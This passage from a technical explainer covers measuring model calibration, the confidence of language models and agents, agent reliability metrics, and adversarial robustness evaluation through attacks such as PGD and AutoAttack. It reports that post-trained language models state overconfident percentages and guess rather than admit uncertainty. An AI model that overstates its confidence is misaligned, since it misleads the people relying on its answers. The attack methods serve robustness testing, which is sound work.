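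*Smooth calibration error* removes the jump. It is the largest value of

|average of w(p) · (y − p)|

over all functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Here p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Without the limit on the slope, the formula gives the ordinary calibration error, since w could then be +1 wherever the network is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. In the example, w would have to jump from −1 to +1 between 49% and 51%. The slope limit prevents that, and the smooth error is only about 0.005.

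*Distance from calibration* measures how far the probabilities would have to move, on average, to reach a perfectly calibrated predictor. Here the distance is at most 0.01, because moving every probability back to 50% would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. *Kernel* methods replace the bins with weighted averages in which nearby predictions count more, though the evaluator usually has to choose how close predictions must be to count as nearby.

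Whether the jump is a defect depends on the use. Gopalan and Hu consider it a symptom of a deeper problem, because a difference in the last digits should not decide whether a network counts as calibrated. But a user who acts only on probabilities above 90% would never act on the predictions of 49% and 51%, even though the network separates cats from dogs perfectly. The smooth error barely reflects that loss, but the ordinary error does. Gopalan and Hu prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who takes the probabilities at face value loses at most twice the true value of the ordinary error compared with the best way of using them.

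### A useless classifier with a perfect score, and the Brier score

Suppose the 10,000 test images contain 1,000 from each of ten classes. A program that predicts "frog" with 10% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero. Calibration does not measure how well a classifier tells the classes apart, so the evaluator needs a score that covers both calibration and this ability.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the score is 0.21² + 0.31² + 0.10² = 0.15 if the picture shows a chicken and 1.11 if it shows a cat. Log loss is another name for cross-entropy, the training loss from the first section. Both are *proper* scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

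The algebra is short for a single event. If it happens with probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q. Its average over all predictions is the squared calibration error. The second term, called refinement error, is small when the forecasts separate events that nearly always happen from events that almost never do. This quality is known as sharpness. Log loss splits in the same way.

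For the 1,000 predictions in the table, the Brier score, which compares each confidence with whether the answer was right, is 0.151. This is the sum of a calibration term of 0.005 and a refinement term of 0.146. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 79.5%, lowers ECE from 0.065 to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.163, because the confidences no longer show which answers are more likely to be right.

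A proper score cannot replace ECE either. A network can have a better Brier score because it is better calibrated or because it is more accurate, and in practice the score mostly reflects accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that Brier score, log loss and classification error were highly correlated across networks. Log loss is also infinite if a network gives the correct class a probability of zero on even one example.

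### Temperature scaling

Adjusting a network's output probabilities can often repair poor calibration without retraining. The standard baseline is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the example with logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "chicken" from 69% to 52%. Accuracy does not change because the order of the classes stays the same.

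The evaluator chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images outside the training set. A large network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, so fitting T on them would make near-total confidence seem justified. The evaluator must measure calibration on a third set. Guo and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for fitting the temperature and 10,000 for testing. If a network has already trained on all 50,000 training images, the evaluator can split the test set instead. Minderer and colleagues split ImageNet's validation images this way, fitting the temperature on 20% and reporting results on the other 80%.

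More flexible recalibration methods have more parameters and can overfit. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, ranking them by how much each lowered the Brier score of the same network. Since recalibration can only preserve or destroy the information in a network's output, any improvement must come from better calibration. Structured matrix scaling, which is carefully regularised, ranked first on average in problems with several classes. Plain matrix scaling, with about as many parameters, barely improved on temperature scaling. Methods that assign one probability to each bin did well on 15-bin ECE but often made the predictions worse by Brier score.

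### Measuring calibration by trying to improve it

If the best possible recalibration lowers a network's Brier score from 0.151 to 0.146, the difference is its squared calibration error. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) extend this principle to other errors, including the average absolute gap that ECE tries to estimate. No fixed proper loss yields the absolute gap, so they use a loss that changes with the prediction. For top-label calibration, the procedure comes down to four steps:

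1. Split the test predictions into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a recalibration map, which estimates from the network's output how often it is really right.
3. On the fifth, check whether the map puts the true probability above or below the stated confidence. If above, record the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. If below, record the confidence minus the outcome.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average.

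In the table's example, a map with all three directions right gives 0.065 on average. If the map wrongly labelled the last group overconfident, that group would contribute −0.005 and the average would fall to 0.055. For a perfectly calibrated network, the recorded differences average zero whatever directions the map assigns, so noise no longer pushes the estimate up. Errors in the map can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE is a lower bound on average, though a single estimate can still be too high by chance.

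To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues replaced the real labels for 344 classifiers of tabular data with random draws from a fitted model, so that they knew the true calibration error. V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for full calibration with several classes. With two classes, it was no more accurate for the absolute gap than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. But most estimators fitted and scored on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of cases, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. With several classes, V-ECE's estimate was typically about 72% of the true absolute error but only 30% of the true squared error. The benchmark contained no images or text.

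The choice of measure depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a network is miscalibrated at all | ECE, compared with simulated scores of a calibrated network |
| Report the size of the top-label error | ECE with equal-mass bins (tends to be high) and V-ECE (tends to be low) |
| Measure full calibration with several classes | V-ECE |
| Get a score that small changes in the probabilities barely affect | Smooth calibration error |
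| Choose a recalibration method for one network | Change in Brier score on separate data |
| Choose between networks | Brier score or log loss, beside accuracy and ECE |

### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were much worse calibrated than older ones. They trained image and document classifiers and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had 4.9%. The deeper network was more accurate but overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the two figures to 1.3% and 2.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 4.6% to 0.8%, which is about what a perfectly calibrated network would score from sampling noise alone.

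Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. ECE rose as networks became deeper or wider. It fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They suggested that larger networks are more able to lower the training loss just by raising their confidence, but did not claim to have shown causation.

Minderer and colleagues tested in 2021 whether the trend had continued. They evaluated 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered versions of it, using 100 equal-mass bins. Some newer families, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated, and they remained better calibrated than the others after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on unaltered images. More pretraining data made no consistent difference. For example,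 one network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

They also asked which of two networks to use when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assumed the user can set aside low-confidence cases for a fixed penalty. In the pairs they compared, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of cases.

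*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image networks were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas earlier networks were typically overconfident. One of the newer networks, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was a uniform lack of confidence that adjusting a single temperature could correct. The ImageNet results did not carry over to four sets of medical images, on which convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the networks were old or new.

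### Calibration on unfamiliar images

All these estimates describe images from the same source as the test set. When the source changes, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. Hekler and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-V2, a newer ImageNet test set. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. It fell because the newer networks had started out underconfident and their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence, not because their confidence estimates were better on unfamiliar images.

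Temperature scaling can therefore worsen calibration on unfamiliar images, because correcting a network's underconfidence on ordinary images removes a margin against overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. On badly corrupted photographs, it raised the ECE of a recent network called EVA by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to keep classifiers calibrated when conditions change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife photographs from different regions. For a single network, the most effective step was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. With this addition, plain temperature scaling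 did at least as well as a method designed for changing conditions. However, the added pictures often made calibration worse on ordinary images, probably because they lower the network's confidence on all images.

Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration on the changed images, as did averaging the predictions of three networks, and doing both gave the best results overall. The advice on textures is reversed for averaged networks, because Roschewitz and colleagues got better calibration by scaling each network separately before averaging, without these unrelated pictures.

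## Measuring the confidence of language models and agents

An evaluator can read an image classifier's confidence from its softmax output. The same method works for a language model on a multiple-choice question, where the next token is A, B, C or D. It fails when the model answers in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, for which a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, but the model's confidence in Paris is at least 90%. Longer answers have too many possible wordings for an evaluator to list them all and add up their probabilities.

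A free-text answer also needs a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, to decide whether it means the same as the reference answer.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

- *Token probabilities.* To get round the wording problem, the evaluator can show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the token "true". This takes one short extra query but requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Training after the next-token stage can also distort these probabilities.
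- *A stated percentage.* The evaluator asks for a number from 0 to 100. This is cheap and works through any chat interface, which is why Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used it. The typical failure is overconfidence, often with the same few numbers every time.
- *Agreement between samples.* The evaluator generates, say, ten answers to the same question and has another language model group them by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. It works because invented answers tend to vary between samples, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. It costs ten times as much as a single answer, plus the grouping, and a misconception that the model repeats every time gets 100%. Small samples also inflate the figure. If a model is split evenly between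 two answers, the larger group in ten samples averages 62%.
- *A trained probe.* A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, whether an answer is right. It is cheap to run, but training it takes access to the activations and a set of graded answers. It works for one model only and may fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

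The method used to measure a model's confidence can greatly change the result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to "true", 0.41 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.45 when it used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

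They also found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when the user supplied it. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when models stated their confidence as a percentage, and attributing the answer to the user reduced ECE by 0.18. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will reduce ECE in this test. The gain may be smaller for the answers a model would actually choose.

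### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and another 1,000 at 10%, and a grader marks 5% of the right answers wrong and 5% of the wrong answers right. At 90% confidence, the grader accepts 855 of the 900 right answers and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 86%. At 10% confidence, it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 14%. The model appears overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 10%, with a measured ECE of 0.04 instead of 0. Testing more questions would not remove this error, because it is a systematic bias.

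A lenient grader can hide overconfidence. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time, a grader that accepts half of its wrong answers will measure its accuracy as 90%.

If people regrade a random sample of answers, the evaluator can estimate u, the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and v, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The corrected accuracy is then

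(measured accuracy − v) / (1 − u − v)

For the 86% above, this gives 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%. The evaluator should check u and v separately at different confidence levels, since a grader may be more lenient towards answers that sound certain. For mathematics, *CALIBER* (2026) reduces the problem by trying fixed rules and symbolic checks first and using a language model as grader only when those fail.

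Wrong answer keys have the same effect, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, calibration was among the measures that improved most.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

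A language model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers, as with the program that predicts "frog" for every image. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that review code. Agent A always reports 70% confidence, while agent B reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If each is right on 700 of 1,000 reviews, A is perfectly calibrated and B has an ECE of 0.125, but only B's confidence helps identify the 300 mistakes. The Brier score, which also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.21 for A and 0.03 for B, where lower is better.

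The usual measure of this ability, called discrimination, is AUROC. This is the same measure as the AUC of a membership test, but it compares the confidence of right and wrong answers. Ties count as half, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. (Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula omits ties, which would give A a score of 0.)

Discrimination matters for *selective answering*, where a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. The 1,000 predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE give three points:

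| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 18.3% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 20.5% |

Their AUROC is 0.70. For agent A the risk is about 30% at any coverage, because choosing among its answers by confidence is no better than choosing at random. Recalibration cannot fix this, because adjusting the confidences without changing their order leaves both AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

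### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then *post-train* it, typically on example conversations (instruction tuning) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or a checking program rate highly. Base models are often well calibrated, and post-training tends to undo this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, in which the probabilities the model assigns to multiple-choice answers match its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not after.

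Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Instruction tuning and the chat format together raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 67.7% to 73.0%, but its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Across the six models, tuning added 0.13 to ECE on average, and the chat format another 0.03.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from them would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should already have made the change. But the model can only learn the change if it can predict, before writing the first word, how its probability will divide among the possible answers. This is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, so the theory predicts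 good calibration only for base models that answer directly. Test results from four families of models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, were consistent with this. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first, and instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. The proof covers only part of the argument, and the rest depends on assumptions about what models can learn in training.

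Calibrated base models can still hallucinate. If someone's birthday was not in a model's training data, the model may spread its probability over many dates, but it still outputs one of them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

The reward used in reinforcement learning directly affects the confidence a model states. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence. This is good evidence that the choice of reward causes the difference, though only for small models. The confidence values a model states before reinforcement learning also matter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors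 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when these values cluster in a narrow range, the model rarely samples others during training. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wider range improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most language model tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers end up with models that guess because they choose and train models by such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

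They propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark, without mentioning any scoring rule:

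| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone. But when the instructions set no penalty for errors and called for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule stated in each question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This test detects overconfidence without asking models for a percentage, but a low score could also mean that a model's confidence was well calibrated and the model didn't use it to decide whether to answer.

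The argument about incentives explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. A model could guess at every question and still accurately report 20% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that calibration error is zero for a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. Explaining overstated percentages also requires evidence from the experiments on rewards, in which training for correctness alone left models overconfident.

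### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching the web or changing a booking. It can fail at any step, and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured this with twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
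| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
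| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity when a rule is broken |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The test set combined 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, with the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, and further tests reworded the instructions or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

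Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A success rate of 0.5 gives 0, because the outcome is a coin toss. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.8², or 0.64, and so does 0.1, because the metric rewards repeatable failure as much as repeatable success.

With five runs, the formula overstates consistency. An agent whose true success rate is 0.5 will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score is 0.20 instead of 0. At a true rate of 0.9, the average is 0.71 instead of 0.64. If C is the score from K runs, using (K·C − 1) / (K − 1) instead removes this bias.

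Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but their handling of reworded instructions varied widely. Recent models broke fewer rules.

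Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Those agents became better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying which tasks they would fail. The main text reports better discrimination on τ-bench, but the appendix describes most models' selective-answering curves there as no better than random. Small samples may explain some of this discrepancy, since the AUROC of an agent that solves 18 of 26 tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.125.

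In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they settled on the metrics before running any experiments. This makes it less likely that they chose metrics to fit the conclusion. But the metrics are less independent of accuracy than the study suggests. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency for that task falls from 1 to 0. The Brier score, the only measure of predictability in the combined score, tends to improve as accuracy rises. The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1, so agents already near that limit have little room to improve. A slow rise in the combined score is therefore hard to compare with a faster rise in accuracy. The low consistency and the stagnant discrimination on GAIA are firmer findings, because they do not depend on how the metrics are combined.

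A simpler measure than outcome consistency is the chance that all five runs succeed. This is 59% for an agent with a success rate of 0.9, 3% for one with a rate of 0.5, and zero for one that always fails. Under either measure, an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask a person when it is unsure, which Pan and colleagues would count as reliable behaviour. They would also count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, whereas τ-bench checks only whether the database ends up in the correct state.

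Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so their robustness scores are averages over ordinary rewordings, format changes and random faults, not worst cases.

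## Measuring robustness to adversarial inputs

An attacker targets a network's weak points, unlike random faults or reworded instructions. To measure adversarial robustness, an evaluator searches for the most harmful allowed change to each test image, as an attacker would, and counts how many images the network still classifies correctly.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as the label "landscape" for a forbidden photograph. The standard benchmarks use untargeted attacks, which are easier and so give a lower, more conservative robustness score.

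Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Evaluators usually assume white-box access, because weights can leak and because a network that resists a fully informed attacker also resists a less informed one.

The last part of the threat model is the perturbation budget r, which depends on a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used four norms, three of which have a standard budget on CIFAR-10:

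| Norm | Size of a change | Standard budget | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | Largest change to any one value | 8/255 | All values move by 8 of 255 brightness levels |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | One value moves by half the range, or all move by 2.3 levels |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 12 | Twelve values go from darkest to brightest, or all move by 1 level |
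| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | None | A few values change completely |

Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels produces a Euclidean change of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. But under the Euclidean budget a single value can move by 127 levels, far more than the 8 allowed under the maximum norm. A network that is robust under one of these limits may therefore fail under another.

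Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change to the image. Leaving the image unchanged is allowed, so an image that the network misclassifies without any attack also counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed test accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

There are too many possible changes to an image to try them all. Even if each value of a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by 8 levels, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations. Attacks therefore use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as training does. They keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to each brightness value, and change those values to increase the loss.

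The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For the maximum norm, its update is

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)))

Here δₜ is the change after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L lists its slopes and α is the step size. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every brightness value of the changed image.
3. Move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the slope matters, not its size.
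4. Project the result back into the allowed set, by cutting any change larger than r back to r and any brightness outside the valid range back to its limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step size is 2, and a value starts 3 levels above its original brightness. If its slope stays positive, it moves to +5 and +7. The next step would take it to +9, so the projection returns it to +8.

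The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the maximum norm limits each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the most harmful change would move every value by the full r in whichever direction raises the loss. A change too small to notice can do so much harm because its effects add up across all the values. Suppose the gap between the two highest logits changes with each brightness value at an average slope of 0.1. Moving one value by 8/255 then shifts the gap by about 0.003, but moving all 3,072 shifts it by about 9.6, which is enough to overturn an answer given with 99.9% confidence. In real networks the slopes change as the image does, so many small steps usually work better than one large one. For the Euclidean norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length r.

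PGD is also the basis of the main defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The training program looks for the weights that give

min over weights of the average over (x, y) of max over |δ| ≤ r of L(f(x + δ), y)

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran 10 PGD steps on each training image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They estimated that each such training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

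### Minimum-norm attacks and the robustness curve

PGD takes a budget and looks for a change that fits within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise |δ| subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

One way to estimate the smallest successful change to an input x is to vary the budget during a PGD search. The attack shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure. The distance d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change it finds, so it is an upper bound on the true minimum.

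These distances give the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget:

ρ(r) = share of test images with d(x) > r

Suppose a network is tested on five images. It gets one wrong without any attack, so that image's distance is zero, and the other four have distances of 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels. Robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 4, 40% at 8, 20% at 10, and zero from 14 upwards. The curve of robust accuracy against budget starts at the test accuracy and never rises. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

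The software that implements an attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 attacks on nine networks. It gave all attacks the same limit on computation and scored each by how close its robustness curve came to the best curve obtained by combining all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, one improved version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so an evaluator who used the second library would have reported much higher robustness. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of random restarts.

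### AutoAttack and attacks in combination

PGD can also fail when the network is extremely confident in the correct class. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.99999999, the gradient of the loss with respect to the class's logit (the probability minus 1) is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even though a small change to the input may still cause a misclassification.

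AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to choose. Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks. Its parts cover different weaknesses:

- *APGD with cross-entropy* is PGD with an automatic step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far, so a poor choice of step size cannot spoil the test.
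- *APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio* replaces the loss. It divides the correct class's lead over the strongest other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so extreme confidence no longer removes the slope.
- *Fast Adaptive Boundary* (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack. It heads for the nearest estimated boundary between classes, and can succeed where raising the loss leads the search in an unhelpful direction.
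- *Square* is a black-box attack. It changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it still works when a defence makes them useless.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly without any attack, and an evaluator then runs two attacks. Attack A makes the network misclassify 350 of the 950, leaving 600 correct, or 60%. Attack B makes it misclassify 330, leaving 620 correct, or 62%. Both attacks succeed on 260 images, so at least one succeeds on 420. The network classifies only 530 images correctly under both attacks, so the evaluator should report 53% as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

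B is the weaker attack, yet it lowers the result by seven points because it breaks 70 images that A misses. A third attack that broke 400 images, all of them among those 420, would not lower it further. An ensemble therefore gains more from attacks that fail on different images than from several strong attacks that fail on the same ones.

### Choosing attacks for a fixed amount of computation

Scionis and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks and added variants that restart from random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Starting with an empty ensemble, their program repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would improve the ensemble most per query. It stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries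 per image.

They chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles compared with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 of 13 networks | 5 of 13 |
| Euclidean | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
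| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The figures for the standard budget are more reliable, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate its curve from ten budgets. Under the maximum norm, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. It also used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image on the 13 networks, because it stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Under the Euclidean norm, AutoAttack was sometimes considerably weaker than the new ensemble. It lowered one ImageNet network's robust accuracy to 20.3%, while the ensemble lowered it to 15.5%.

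The ensembles came within about 2% of the best result the whole pool could achieve, but stronger attacks may exist outside the pool. All seven attacks need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that hide gradients.

An evaluator can also save computation by stopping early, because more queries can only lower a robustness curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an existing network's curve after 12,000, the new network is less robust against these attacks at every budget, and the evaluator can reject it without running the other 8,000 queries.

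### Rankings that change with the budget and the norm

Robustness curves can cross, so which of two networks is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten Euclidean budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. One network had higher robust accuracy than another at the standard budget (71.1% against 58.9%) but lower robust accuracy at larger budgets. Under the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

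Some of these changes in rank may be noise. At the standard budget, three of the ImageNet defences scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% on 1,000 images, which is too close to rank them confidently. Under the maximum norm, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of curves that crossed beyond the standard budget, so the order at that budget mostly holds for stronger attackers too.

The choice of norm makes a larger difference than the choice of budget. These are AutoAttack results for four CIFAR-10 networks at the standard budgets:

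| Norm used in adversarial training | Maximum | Euclidean | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Euclidean | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

The networks also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the norm. But the first row shows that one number can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 defences by the area under their curves, the network in that row came first under the maximum norm and in the bottom half under each of the others. Training on all three norms did not produce a network that was near the top on each.

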